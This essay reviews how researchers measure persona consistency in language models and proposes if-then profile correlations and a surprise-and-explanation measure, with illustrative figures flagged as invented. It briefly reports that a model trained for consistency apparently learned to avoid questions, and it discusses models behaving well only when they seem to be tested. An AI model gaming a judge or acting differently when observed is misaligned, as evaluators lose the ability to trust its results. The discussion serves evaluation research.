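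It is hard to say how closely these scores match human judgement. The paper's text gives an average Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement for more than two raters) of 0.40 between the judge and people and 0.06 among the people themselves, but its tables give 0.55 and 0.30. In both sets of figures, people agreed with the judge more than with each other, which partly reflects how little they agreed about consistency. The weakest result was for Q&A consistency in open-ended chat, where the judge and the human raters agreed on 49.6% of cases, no better than random guessing between two labels.

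The researchers then trained Llama-8B by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce replies that earn a high score, in this case for prompt-to-line consistency. That score rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% in education and 37.6% in mental health. According to the abstract, the method "reduces inconsistency by over 55%", but this seems to describe only open-ended conversation, where the figure is a rise in consistency rather than a fall in inconsistency. If the model started from the 0.62 reported earlier, a rise of 58.5% would take it to 0.98, leaving almost no inconsistent lines. A score that close to perfect is a reason to check what the model has learned to do, which Kim and colleagues later did.

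### Scoring sentence by sentence

A single score for a long reply can hide lapses that cancel out. In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write about its day as someone neither extroverted nor introverted. In one essay, the writer has coffee, works, talks to a few people and reads. In another, the writer loves brainstorming with friends, suddenly wants to be alone, goes out again and regrets it. A judge that rates each essay as a whole puts both in the middle of the scale.

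Their method divides a reply into sentences and has GPT-4o rate each one from 1 to 5 on the relevant trait, leaving out sentences that reveal nothing about it. Three metrics follow from these ratings. The first, accuracy, is the share of the $n$ rated sentences whose rating $s_i$ falls in the range for the assigned persona:

$$\text{ACC}_{\text{atom}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[s_i \in \text{target range}]$$

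Internal consistency measures how little the ratings vary within one reply, whatever their level:

$$\text{IC}_{\text{atom}} = 1 - \frac{2 \times \text{standard deviation of the ratings}}{\text{highest possible rating} - \text{lowest possible rating}}$$

This score is 1 when every sentence has the same rating, and 0 when half the sentences are rated 1 and half are rated 5. Retest consistency, which runs from −1 to 1, compares the distributions of ratings across repeated answers to the same prompt using the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another.

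The uneventful essay gets full marks for accuracy and internal consistency, and the restless one gets 0 and 0.06. The metrics detect the difference, but the restless writer isn't obviously out of character. Someone who enjoys company, finds it draining and can't decide whether to stay in is a recognisable kind of person, and "neither extroverted nor introverted" describes her reasonably well. The scoring requires every sentence to be moderate, although a moderate temperament can also mean moving between two moods.

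The full study tested 12 models on 15 personas, a high, neutral and low version of each of five personality traits. Each model answered interview questions, wrote essays and wrote social media posts, doing each task 30 times per persona. GPT-4o's sentence ratings agreed fairly well with human judgment. When six people ranked 250 pairs of sentences by how strongly they expressed a trait, their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.67 to 0.76, depending on the trait.

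The sentence-level accuracy score correlated at 0.91 with the whole-reply score, so the whole-reply score, which takes less computation, would do for many purposes. The two differed most for low-trait personas, such as a careless or disagreeable person, where a reply could fit the persona on average and still contain sentences that didn't. Internal consistency correlated at only about 0.4 with the older scores, so it more clearly measured something new.

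Accuracy was also highest for the most likeable personas. When GPT-4o wrote social media posts, 95% of its sentences fitted the high-trait personas (open, conscientious, extroverted, agreeable and emotionally stable), against 43% for the low-trait ones and 19% for the neutral ones. Consistency alone is not enough to show that a model is playing the assigned persona. When the persona was neither open-minded nor close-minded, only 3% of GPT-4o's sentences fitted it, yet they scored 0.77 for internal consistency and 0.92 for retest consistency. GPT-4o was consistently presenting an open-minded character instead, probably because it had reverted to something close to its default Assistant.

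### The same persona in different tasks

Ines might sound like herself at the counter and like nobody in particular when someone asks her to write an essay. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) tests for this by giving models personas from four categories (happiness, occupation, personality and political stance) and setting them five kinds of task, from surveys to conversations of several turns. A classification of each response shows which trait the persona displays, and the metric is the entropy of the resulting labels:

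$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of responses with label $k$. Entropy is 0 if the persona comes across the same way every time and highest when the labels are evenly split. The study treats scores below 0.25 as good and scores above 0.5 as poor.

Models were usually most consistent in the category their persona belonged to, so a persona defined by its politics was most consistent in its politics. Sometimes they were also consistent in a category that the persona's description never mentioned. If a model told only that it is an economist reliably comes across as introverted, it has filled in the rest of the character from a stereotype or from its own default. This behavior scores as consistent on the metric, though a critic would be more likely to call the result a stock character.

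Results were steadier in surveys than in chat. The scoring may exaggerate some of the inconsistency, because it counts neutral replies as inconsistent. For example, a pharmacist who keeps her politics out of a conversation about antibiotics is behaving normally, but she would score as inconsistent.

More recent studies compare kinds of evidence as well as kinds of task. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) gathers each persona's answers to 18 self-description questions, 30 multiple-choice items with a fixed score for each option, and 18 open-ended questions scored by a judge. The self-description questions are asked five times, in a different order each time, to check whether order alone changes the result. Order made no difference in 61% of 9,000 scores, although the largest gap was 2.67 points.

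*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) separates a persona's style into three parts: using the right register, keeping the same style from turn to turn, and reflecting the persona's own point of view. Most models did well on the first two and worse on the third. Ines could pass the first two by staying terse and dry all night, but fail the third by giving the same advice as any other pharmacist or the plain Assistant.

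### The one-sentence bot

A persona that is perfectly consistent but obviously useless is a good control for any consistency metric. Suppose a bot has Ines's description and answers everything with "I'm a night-shift pharmacist, and I have no patience for small talk." The father gets this reply when he tells it about his daughter's seizure, and again when he asks how many tablets to give her. The bot is hypothetical, so the table shows scores derived from the metrics' formulas, assuming that the sentence-level judge rates agreeableness and that the persona's target is low.

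| Metric | Score for the one-sentence bot | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction detection | 0 contradictions | no |
| Prompt-to-line consistency | 1 | no |
| Line-to-line consistency | 1 | no |
| Q&A consistency | 0.4, or up to 1 | sometimes |
| Sentence-level accuracy, internal consistency and retest consistency | 1, 1 and 1 | no |
| Entropy across tasks | 0, the best possible | no, if its answers can be scored |

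The Q&A result depends on how the model is probed. If the bot answers the probes with its usual sentence, it would get only two of the five right, the ones about her job and her dislike of small talk. But in the procedure of Abdulhai and colleagues, the underlying model answers in a separate prompt that includes the description, so a model that repeats itself only in conversation could get all five right. The cross-task metric might also be hard to apply to a survey, since the sentence doesn't choose any of the options.

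Real models do a less extreme version of what the bot does. Shin, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, found that models tend to work in every fact from their description, whether or not it fits. One persona, asked about its favourite hobby, knitting, brought up its tattoo. The researchers varied how much of the description four models received and examined their replies to messages unrelated to it. A standard consistency score, produced by a classifier trained on Dialogue NLI, rose from 0.11 when the models saw no description to 0.92 when they saw all of it. Irrelevant use of the persona also rose, so the models scored highest when they brought in the most irrelevant details.

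Kim and colleagues' framework, PICon, catches the bot by asking whether it answers the question. It puts 50 questions to a persona, 10 about basic facts such as age and occupation and 40 that follow up on its earlier answers. Cooperativeness is the share of substantive answers, and the non-contradiction rate is the share of answers that don't conflict with anything the persona has said before, counted from its first substantive answer. Internal consistency is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

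$$\text{IC} = \frac{2 \times S_{\text{coop}} \times S_{\text{nc}}}{S_{\text{coop}} + S_{\text{nc}}}$$

If one of the 50 questions asks what the bot does for a living, the bot has a cooperativeness of 0.02 and a non-contradiction rate of 1, for a combined score of about 0.04. It would still get a perfect score on PICon's retest measure, which repeats the basic questions at the end and checks whether the answers are the same.

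Kim and colleagues applied this test to 63 people and to eight groups of personas, including the model that Abdulhai and colleagues had trained for consistency. That model's non-contradiction rate was 0.96, slightly above the human average of 0.94. Its cooperativeness was 0.20, compared with 0.86 for people, because many of its replies had nothing to do with the question. Its internal consistency was 0.31, compared with 0.90 for people.

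Training on prompt-to-line consistency may plausibly have taught the model to avoid questions, since a judge that never sees the question can't penalise an irrelevant answer. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the trained model was small, five of the other groups ran on the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash, and the results don't include the same small model before training. Five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than real people did, so a lower rate of contradiction does not by itself make a persona more lifelike.

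Shin, Lee and Lim propose a different remedy, the Persona Appropriateness Score (PAS). It compares the topics of the user's last message with the topics of the reply, counting only topics in the persona's description and putting everything else under one extra heading:

$$\text{PAS}_i = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P^u \,\|\, M) + D_{\text{KL}}(P^r \,\|\, M)}{2}}$$

$P^u$ and $P^r$ are the shares of each topic in the message and the reply, $M$ is their average, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With logarithms to base 2, the score is 1 if the topics match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. The overall PAS is the harmonic mean of the average score on messages that touch on the persona and the average on messages that don't. The one-sentence bot always talks about itself, so it gets 0 on messages that don't touch on the persona and 0 overall.

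PAS would probably also give Ines a better score than prompt-to-line consistency did. Dogs aren't in her description, so both the father's remark and her question about the dog fall under the extra heading, and they match. But there is only weak evidence that PAS tracks what people think. Its correlation with human ratings of appropriateness was 0.093, so it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in them. The older metrics had even lower correlations, between −0.043 and 0.026. There is better evidence that overuse itself bothers people. When the researchers suppressed it by adjusting the model's internal activity, human raters judged the new replies more appropriate in 60% to 76% of comparisons.

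Another way to measure persona consistency is to record which parts of the persona's description the model never shows. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests models that play users who need help from a computer-using agent. A judge marks each of 11 parts of a user's profile as clearly expressed, weakly expressed, not expressed or contradicted. Only 11.1% of test cases contained a contradiction, so a check for contradictions alone would have passed most of them, even though the models clearly expressed only 15.4% of the profile on average.

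However, a low rate of expression isn't always a fault. Under the audit rules in *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a persona can be consistent with an attribute without mentioning it in every conversation. The scoring guide in *DynSess* (2026) applies to the whole conversation. A character starts with 3 points out of 5, stays there if it is flat but breaks no rules, and earns more only by reacting in different ways that suit the persona, so the one-sentence bot could hardly score above 3.

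### What has to stay the same

Contradiction detection checks whether a persona's facts stay the same and whether its statements fit annotators' judgments of what one person was likely to say. Prompt-to-line consistency compares what the persona says with its description, line-to-line consistency compares it with the persona's earlier statements, and Q&A consistency checks whether the persona's answers to a set of questions stay the same. Sentence-level scoring checks whether a trait appears at the same strength from one sentence to the next, and the cross-task metric checks whether the same trait appears in a survey and a chat.

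In each case, the reference is something the character has or says, and it is assumed to stay fixed. *ArcANE* (2026) makes the same criticism of role-play benchmarks, which mostly treat a character as a "static target" even though events in a story ought to change it. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may penalise justified changes. For their simulated patients, for example, consistency means continuing to show the condition. The researchers had a good reason for this, as untrained models tended to play patients who recovered after a few kind words, but the metrics could also penalise a patient who improved slowly and believably.

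PersonaChatBench makes one exception, for personas that change their minds for a reason. None of the formulas measures whether a character keeps the same way of responding to different people, as Ines does when she cuts off a bored customer but lets a frightened one talk about his dog.

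## Aristotle's consistency and behaviour that varies with the situation

Aristotle, in *Poetics*, his treatise on tragedy from the fourth century BC, left room for characters who treat different people differently. He lists four things that a playwright should aim for in a character:

1. The character should be good. Words and actions express character when they reveal a moral purpose, and the character is good if the purpose is good.
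2. The character should be appropriate, with qualities that suit the kind of person portrayed.
3. The character should be true to life. Aristotle treats this as separate from being good or appropriate but says little else about it.
4. The character should be consistent. Even someone who is inconsistent by nature must be "consistently inconsistent".

That last phrase can be read in two ways. It could mean only that an erratic character must be erratic throughout. CriticaLink's *Guide to Book XV*, a University of Hawaii study guide, comes close to this reading. Or it could mean that the variation itself needs a pattern. A soldier who is brave in battle and timid at home is a consistent character if being at home always makes him timid. This stronger reading fits better with Aristotle's rule that a character's actions should follow necessarily or probably from who he is. It is also more useful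 for testing personas, because under the weaker reading almost any behaviour would count as consistent for a persona whose system prompt calls it moody.

Aristotle's other requirements depend more on the society he lived in. He allows that a woman or a slave can be good, but in the same passage he calls women inferior and slaves worthless. His idea of appropriate character depends heavily on sex and rank. He thinks manly courage and cleverness are unsuitable in a woman, and he criticises the speech that one playwright gave to the heroine Melanippe. "True to life" sounds more neutral, but CriticaLink takes it to mean that characters should have the attributes expected of similar people in real life, which would allow the same assumptions about sex and rank.

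By this standard Ines is badly drawn, because she is a clever woman. Nobody would put such a standard in a scoring guide today, but a vague instruction could have a similar effect. An automatic judge asked whether a reply is "appropriate for a pharmacist" may rely on stereotypes of pharmacists. A safer criterion is whether the reply suits the persona's description, the job she is doing and the customer she is talking to. Asking a customer what other medicines he takes is appropriate because the job requires it, whether or not it fits the stereotype.

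### If-then profiles

Psychologists faced a version of Aristotle's problem when they tried to measure personality. For decades they expected people who were friendlier or more conscientious than others in one situation to be so in the next, but the correlations were consistently low, though not zero. The usual remedy was to average each person's behaviour over many situations. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that averaging throws away some of the most distinctive information about a person. They compared it to studying only the climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who looked only at such averages would give up on predicting the weather.

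They proposed recording how a person's behaviour changes between situations as a set of if-then relations: if A, she does X, but if B, she does Y. Their main evidence came from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. The observers recorded what the children did in five situations: when another child teased or threatened them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult warned them, praised them or gave them time out.

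The researchers then adjusted each child's profile to show only how the child's behaviour differed from what was normal for the group in each situation. Without this step, most profiles would look alike, since children in general behave differently when teased than when praised. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. A second child showed almost the reverse pattern and was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way.

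To test whether such profiles were stable, the researchers divided the encounters into two samples, made a profile from each and correlated the two. If departures from the norm were only noise, the correlations would average zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. These averages are modest, and children varied a good deal. The correlation was 0.89 for the child who reacted to warnings and 0.49 for the one who reacted to friendliness. Some patterns held even among the three unpleasant situations, where the correlations averaged 0.48 for verbal aggression but only 0.08 for whining.

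People may recognise this kind of consistency in themselves. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed a study in which observers had recorded the conscientiousness of 63 college students in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more uniform across situations than those who didn't. But their if-then profiles were much more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, compared with almost none for the other students.

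Observers also use these patterns to judge personality. In *Incorporating If ... Then ... Personality Signatures in Person Perception*, Kammrath, Mendoza-Denton and Mischel (2005) report that people in the second of their three studies inferred someone's motives from that person's stable if-then pattern, and that these inferred motives shaped which traits they saw. Readers probably make sense of Ines's patience with the frightened father in much the same way.

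### A warmth profile for Ines

Researchers could test a persona in the same way. The adaptation below is not from the literature, and its scores are invented. A researcher chooses one trait and several situations, runs each situation in fresh conversations, and has a judge score the trait from 0 to 10. The average score for each situation gives a profile. An independent batch of conversations gives a second profile, and the measure is the correlation between them:

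$$r = \frac{\sum_k (a_k - \bar{a})(b_k - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (a_k - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_k (b_k - \bar{b})^2}}$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the scores for situation $k$ in the two batches, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the batch averages. The result is 1 if the profiles have the same shape, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the other turned upside down.

The table shows warmth scores for Ines and for an erratic persona.

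| Situation | Ines, batch 1 | Ines, batch 2 | Erratic persona, batch 1 | Erratic persona, batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks a routine question about antibiotics | 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| A bored customer wants to chat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A father's daughter has just had a seizure | 8 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| A regular customer thanks her | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Average** | **3.75** | **3.75** | **3.75** | **3.75** |

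For Ines, the numerator is 18.75 and the denominator is √(24.75 × 14.75), or about 19.11, so the correlation is about 0.98. For the erratic persona, the correlation is −12.25 / 24.75, or about −0.50. The averages are all the same, so the two personas can't be distinguished by their means.

The entropy metric in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* couldn't either, because it pools the labels a persona receives on different questions within one kind of task. If a judge labelled each persona warm with one customer in four, both would have an entropy of 0.81, which counts as poor in that study, even though Ines is warm to the same frightened man every time.

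The correlation is unaffected by any change that leaves the shape of the profile the same. If Ines had scored 4, 4, 10 and 5 in the second batch, the correlation would be exactly 1, even though she had become two points warmer with everybody. The averages show this change, so a researcher should report them as well.

### Choosing the situations

The result depends heavily on which situations the researcher picks. Mischel and Shoda warn that the profile will be unstable and meaningless if the situations differ in ways that don't matter to the person. Earlier studies had mostly defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking. Mischel and Shoda preferred psychological features, such as criticism or lack of attention, which can occur in any setting. To find the features that mattered at the camp, the researchers asked children and staff to describe particular children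 as fully as they could, and collected the conditions attached to these descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses".

A similar method would work for Ines. Readers could describe her after looking at a few dozen transcripts, and the researcher could note each situation they introduce with "when". Fear and small talk would probably come up often. Readers probably wouldn't mention how the customer paid, and any variation in her behaviour with payment method would be mostly noise.

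Persona studies often define situations in the older way, as tasks. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, models expressed happy and sad personas more consistently than political ones, and the consistency of the political personas varied widely between tasks. The responses showed that some chat questions made it hard to express a political opinion. Answers to a question about favourite music, for example, are weak evidence of whether a persona's politics are stable.

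Four situations are also too few. Suppose a persona is warm to one randomly chosen customer in each batch, with the same four scores as in the table. A quarter of the time, it will be warm to the same customer in both batches, and the correlation will then be at least 0.96. So the 0.98 for Ines is weak evidence by itself. With eight situations, three of them involving frightened customers, three random peaks would all fall in the same places only once in 56 times. More batches also help, and they are much easier to run with a language model than at a summer camp.

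Averaging many conversations in each batch makes the scores more reliable, but it can hide erratic behaviour. A persona that is warm in a random quarter of its conversations will have nearly the same average in every situation, as will a persona that is mildly cool to everyone. The researcher has to look at the spread of scores within each situation to tell them apart.

Such flat profiles are a problem for the measure. If a persona gets the same score everywhere, the correlation is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. A nearly flat profile can get a bad score even when hardly anything has changed. For example, 4, 4, 4, 5 followed by 5, 4, 4, 4 gives −0.33. The camp study had a similar problem with physical aggression. Only one child all summer was physically aggressive after praise from an adult, so there were almost no differences between children in that situation and the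 researchers couldn't compute the profiles.

One remedy is to report the average absolute difference between the two batches alongside the correlation. This difference is 0.5 for the nearly flat persona, 0.5 for Ines and 3.5 for the erratic one, but it would be 0 for the one-sentence bot. To detect that bot, a researcher could ask readers who have seen only the description of Ines to predict her scores. They would surely predict a peak for the frightened father, which the bot's scores lack. This test comes close to a usable version of Aristotle's "appropriate", although readers' predictions can contain stereotypes too.

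The table also leaves out the adjustment for what is normal in each situation. Nearly any persona, including the default Assistant, would be kinder to a frightened father than to someone with a routine question. Suppose a group of other personas averages 5, 6, 9 and 6 in these situations, with the same spread in each. Relative to them, Ines scores −3, −4, −1 and −3 in the first batch and −2, −4, −2 and −3 in the second. The correlation between batches falls to 0.76 because the other personas share part of her pattern. She is cooler than the group average with every customer, most of all with the one who wants to chat. Raw scores are better for checking whether a pattern repeats, and adjusted scores are better for checking whether it is specific to Ines or comes from the underlying model.

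Even 0.76 is well above the average for verbal aggression at the camp. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since observations of children are noisier than repeated runs of a model, but they suggest that a lifelike persona doesn't need to score close to 1.

A high score doesn't make a persona coherent either. If Ines were warm only to customers whose surnames began with M, she would score just as high, but no reader could explain why she behaved that way.

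### Constant values and a changing manner

The makers of general-purpose assistants also have to decide what may vary. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic lets Claude's tone vary with the context but wants its character and values to stay fundamentally the same in creative writing, philosophy, technical problems and difficult emotional conversations. Anthropic comes close to an if-then rule for emotional expression when it says that, in professional settings, Claude might keep any minor emotional reactions to itself unless someone asks. It also asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing or observing it.

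A trait such as playfulness may have peaks in its profile, provided that they recur in the same situations, but some values should stay the same across situations. Correlation is the wrong measure for those values. Suppose a judge scores how accurately Ines explains the risks of a drug, and she gets 10, 10, 6 and 10 in both batches because she plays the risks down to calm the frightened father. The correlation is a perfect 1, but she is consistently inconsistent in a way that could hurt someone. A model that behaved well only when a prompt looked like a test would also have a very stable profile.

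Aristotle makes something like this division between values and manner. Later in the same chapter of the *Poetics*, he advises playwrights to imitate good portrait painters, who keep the likeness but make the sitter handsomer. A quick-tempered man should appear both quick-tempered and good, as Achilles does in Homer. Such a man's temper can depend on who has provoked him without putting his goodness in doubt.

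The case for constant values is largely practical. Anthropic wants Claude to have a stable identity because this makes its behaviour more predictable, and it thinks such stability is likely to go along with good character more generally. A model's test results are of little use if its values change after the test. If a user could change those values by proposing a role-play, the model's safeguards would offer little protection. There is also a good case for letting manner vary, since the briskness that suits a programmer would be unkind to a grieving widow.

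Manner and values are hard to separate. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) analysed 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, spread evenly over three Claude models and 20 languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values each response expressed, and the researchers reduced these labels to four axes, one of which runs from warmth to rigour. Even after controls for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian.

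The axis between warmth and rigour covers more than an assistant's manner, because the rigour end includes accuracy and transparency. In the researchers' example, two people ask Claude for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and the difference in tone may lead them to different beliefs about how good the plan is.

The four axes together account for only 15% of the variation in Claude's expressed values, and models differed much less than individual conversations did. Anthropic says that it didn't deliberately choose this variation and isn't sure how much of it is desirable. The data would suit a profile correlation well. Someone could randomly split each model's conversations in half, calculate the average warmth in each of the 20 languages for both halves, and correlate the two sets of averages, which would give 20 points instead of four. However, a language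 is a rather superficial kind of situation, like the camp's dining hall, and differing conventions of politeness might explain more.

Another objection is that an assistant can have constant values without showing them equally in every reply. An assistant that was as cautious about a limerick as about an overdose would have poor judgement. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic just analyzed 700,000 Claude conversations*, an earlier analysis found that Claude largely kept to being helpful, honest and harmless while adapting its values to contexts ranging from relationship advice to historical analysis. For a value such as caution, it is therefore better to test whether it varies with the situation in a stable pattern than whether it stays at the same level everywhere.

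Some of the tools for such a test already exist. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes scoring guides that rate a response from 0, if it strongly opposes a given value, to 6, if it strongly favours it. Researchers used the scores to measure how much models disagreed on more than 300,000 generated scenarios. They could use the same ratings to track how one model's emphasis on a value changes between situations.

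It also matters whose values stay constant. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, points out that particular groups write these constitutions, so the resulting models may reflect particular cultural perspectives. Pourdavood tested Claude Sonnet on 55 items from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, asking them both directly and as realistic requests for advice. An assistant that consistently applies one society's idea of proper conduct everywhere still repeats the mistake in Aristotle's criterion of appropriateness.

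Strict rules of manner can make a persona respond consistently even when the response is inappropriate. If the system prompt for Ines told her to ask frightened customers about their pets, she would ask even a woman whose dog had just died, and her warmth profile might still look excellent. Anthropic says that no document can anticipate every case and that it tries to cultivate "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually". A persona with such judgement can make exceptions, which lower the correlation.

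It therefore seems reasonable to demand strict constancy only in a few things, such as honesty and how a model behaves when the context suggests nobody is watching. Its manner need only show a pattern over many conversations. Ines might occasionally be short with a frightened customer, as a real pharmacist might after a long night, but she should never be less accurate about the dose.

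## Forster's test of convincing surprise

A persona becomes predictable once someone has learned its if-then pattern. The English novelist E. M. Forster thought the fullest characters in fiction can still surprise a reader. He divided characters into flat and round in *Aspects of the Novel* (1927). His chapter on the distinction, republished by Standard Ebooks as *People (Continued)*, explains it mostly through examples.

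A flat character in its purest form consists of one idea or quality, so a single sentence can express it. For Mrs Micawber in Dickens's *David Copperfield*, the sentence is "I never will desert Mr. Micawber," and she never does. Caleb Balderstone, a servant in a novel by Walter Scott, exists only to hide his master's poverty and has no pleasures or troubles of his own.

Forster saw two main advantages in flat characters. Readers recognise them as soon as they appear, and remember them easily afterwards because events never change them. A developer might want both from a chatbot, since a customer who returns after a month should find the same manner. Some role-play evaluations also consider distinctness, which makes a character easier to recognise. *EvolvingWorld*, for instance, treats it as a flaw if all the characters in a scene have nearly identical motivations.

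Flat characters become boring, at least when they are serious. Forster's example is a Sussex farmer in a popular novel who keeps saying that he'll plough up a bit of gorse, until the reader no longer cares whether he does. Forster thought the farmer could keep his repeated line and still become round if the novelist connected the gorse with the rest of his life. The gorse would then be an obsession he has rather than his whole character.

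A round character, in Forster's words, is "capable of surprising in a convincing way". A character that never surprises is flat, and one that surprises without convincing is "a flat pretending to be round". Because the test is about what a character is capable of, it extends to situations outside the plot. Forster says that Jane Austen's characters are ready for a longer life than her plots require, and he imagines what would have happened in *Persuasion* if Louisa Musgrove had died of her fall. He is sure that the survivors would have reacted properly and shown new sides of themselves. A critic can only imagine how a character would respond to such a change, but anyone can put a language model persona in a new situation and read its response.

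### How Lady Bertram leaves her formula

Forster's most detailed example is Lady Bertram in Austen's *Mansfield Park*, who spends most of the novel on a sofa with her pug. Her formula is "I am kindly, but must not be fatigued." Near the end, one of her daughters elopes and the other leaves her husband for a lover. Forster used to think that Lady Bertram should have called this dreadful and exhausting, and then mentioned that she had dropped a stitch. Austen instead has her judge it severely, in a single sentence that Forster reads clause by clause:

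1. Lady Bertram "did not think deeply". This is exactly what the formula predicts.
2. With Sir Thomas, her husband, to guide her, she "thought justly on all important points". She always relies on him, but here her reliance pushes her towards a moral judgement that she would not have sought.
3. She therefore saw what had happened "in all its enormity". Forster calls this the moral fortissimo, very strong but carefully introduced.
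4. She neither tried to think little of the guilt nor asked her niece Fanny to help her do so. Normally she does both, so the negatives remind readers of her usual self.

Lady Bertram is nearly flat again by the end of the sentence, so a surprise can be convincing without changing a character permanently. This one is convincing because her habit of deferring to Sir Thomas leads her to a judgement readers wouldn't expect from her. If she had reached the same judgement without his help, it would have been at least as surprising but harder to believe.

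### Vague criteria and a preference for complexity

*Character* points out that Forster's criteria are vague, especially where he uses development to explain roundness. His test refers only to surprise, and Lady Bertram passes it although she is much the same at the end of the book as at the start. But he also says that readers never need to watch flat characters for development, and that events change one of his round characters, Becky Sharp in *Vanity Fair*.

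Computing researchers who borrowed the terms have filled this gap in different ways. For *CharacterChat*, Schmitt and Buschek (2021) built a chatbot that helped writers invent a character through conversation. They took roundness to mean having several qualities, so their bot prompted writers for up to 31 attributes, such as the character's biggest fear. *Long Story Generation via Knowledge Graph and Literary Theory* (2025) describes round characters as complex and evolving, and *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026), which presents a writing tool, also describes them as tending to develop. Brei and colleagues define flat characters as both predictable and unchanging. Lady Bertram would be round under a test of surprise but flat under a test of lasting change.

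*Character* also objects that critics nearly always treat complex characters as better than simple ones, whatever the genre needs. Forster objects to this preference too. He quotes the writer Norman Douglas, who accused novelists of choosing two or three striking facets of a person and ignoring the rest. Forster agrees that this is bad in a biography, because no human being is simple, but says that a complex novel often needs flat people as well as round ones. He says that nearly all of Dickens's characters are flat yet give a wonderful feeling of human depth.

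The same caution applies to personas. A parcel-tracking bot doesn't need inner conflict, and Ines should never surprise anyone about a dose. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) sensibly allows for this in fiction. The researchers asked eight people with expertise in creative writing how to assess short stories, and turned the answers into 14 yes-or-no tests. One is whether the story has turns that are "both surprising and appropriate". Another, for which the paper cites Forster, is whether each character is developed at "the appropriate complexity level", so a minor character can pass while remaining simple.

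### Measuring surprise and explanation

Forster's test has two parts, and no published measure appears to score a persona on both. The measure below is new, and its figures are invented.

A researcher chooses a situation $s$ and a fixed list of actions that the persona might take in it. The researcher also needs a one-sentence formula $F$ and a full record $R$, which contains the persona's description and everything it has said and done up to that moment. Someone then estimates how likely each action is, first from the formula alone and then from the full record. For the action $a$ that the persona actually takes,

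$$\text{surprise} = -\log_2 p(a \mid F, s)$$

$$\text{explanatory gain} = \log_2 \frac{p(a \mid R, s)}{p(a \mid F, s)}$$

Surprise and gain are both measured in bits. An action with a probability of one half has 1 bit of surprise, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. The gain is the number of bits of surprise that the record removes. It is zero if the record does not change the action's probability, and negative if the record makes the action less likely. The record must exclude the action itself. Otherwise the estimator would give every action a probability of 1, and every action would look perfectly explained.

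Suppose the formula for Ines is "I give the right dose and I don't chat." In the record, she is also gentle with frightened customers, and earlier that night she let a nervous teenager talk about his exams while she found his inhaler. The father whose daughter has had a seizure starts talking about his dog while he waits for his prescription.

| What Ines does | Probability from the formula | Probability from the full record | Surprise (bits) | Gain (bits) |
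|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the dog's name and keeps him talking | 1/32 | 1/4 | 5 | 3 |
| Starts explaining tax law | 1/32 | 1/32 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains the dose and ignores the dog | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tells him she has no time for stories | 1/4 | 1/32 | 2 | −3 |
| Does something else | 3/16 | 3/16 | | |

Ines's question about the dog is a convincing surprise. It carries five bits of surprise without the record and two with it, so she remains somewhat unpredictable even to a reader who knows her well. The lecture on tax law is just as surprising without the record, but the record makes it no more likely, so there Ines is, in Forster's terms, a flat character pretending to be round. Her explanation of the dose is predictable with or without the record.

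Forster doesn't discuss actions like the fourth, in which Ines tells the father that she has no time for stories. This fits the formula well, and a judge given only the formula would call it consistent. But it is unlikely given the record, and the negative gain shows that Ines has become a caricature of herself.

One good surprise doesn't prove that a persona is capable of surprising, so the researcher should run the scene many times and average the gains. If Ines takes each action as often as the full record predicts, the average is

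$$\sum_a p(a \mid R, s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a \mid R, s)}{p(a \mid F, s)} = \frac{1}{4}(3) + \frac{1}{32}(-3) \approx 0.66 \text{ bits}$$

The other actions contribute nothing because their gains are zero. For a completely flat character, such as the one-sentence bot, the record adds nothing to the formula, so the average is zero in every scene.

### Where the measure could fail

Human readers could estimate the probabilities by spreading 100 points over the list of actions. One group should see only the formula and another the full record, since nobody can forget a record after reading it. However, people are bad at estimating small probabilities. A reader who gives the question about the dog 1 point puts its surprise at 6.6 bits, one who gives it 5 points puts it at 4.3 bits, and one who gives it no points makes it infinite. The measure is therefore least reliable for the most surprising actions,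 which are the ones that matter most to the test.

A language model could make both estimates in separate conversations, which is cheaper. But if the same model also plays Ines, it may rate its own habits as convincing.

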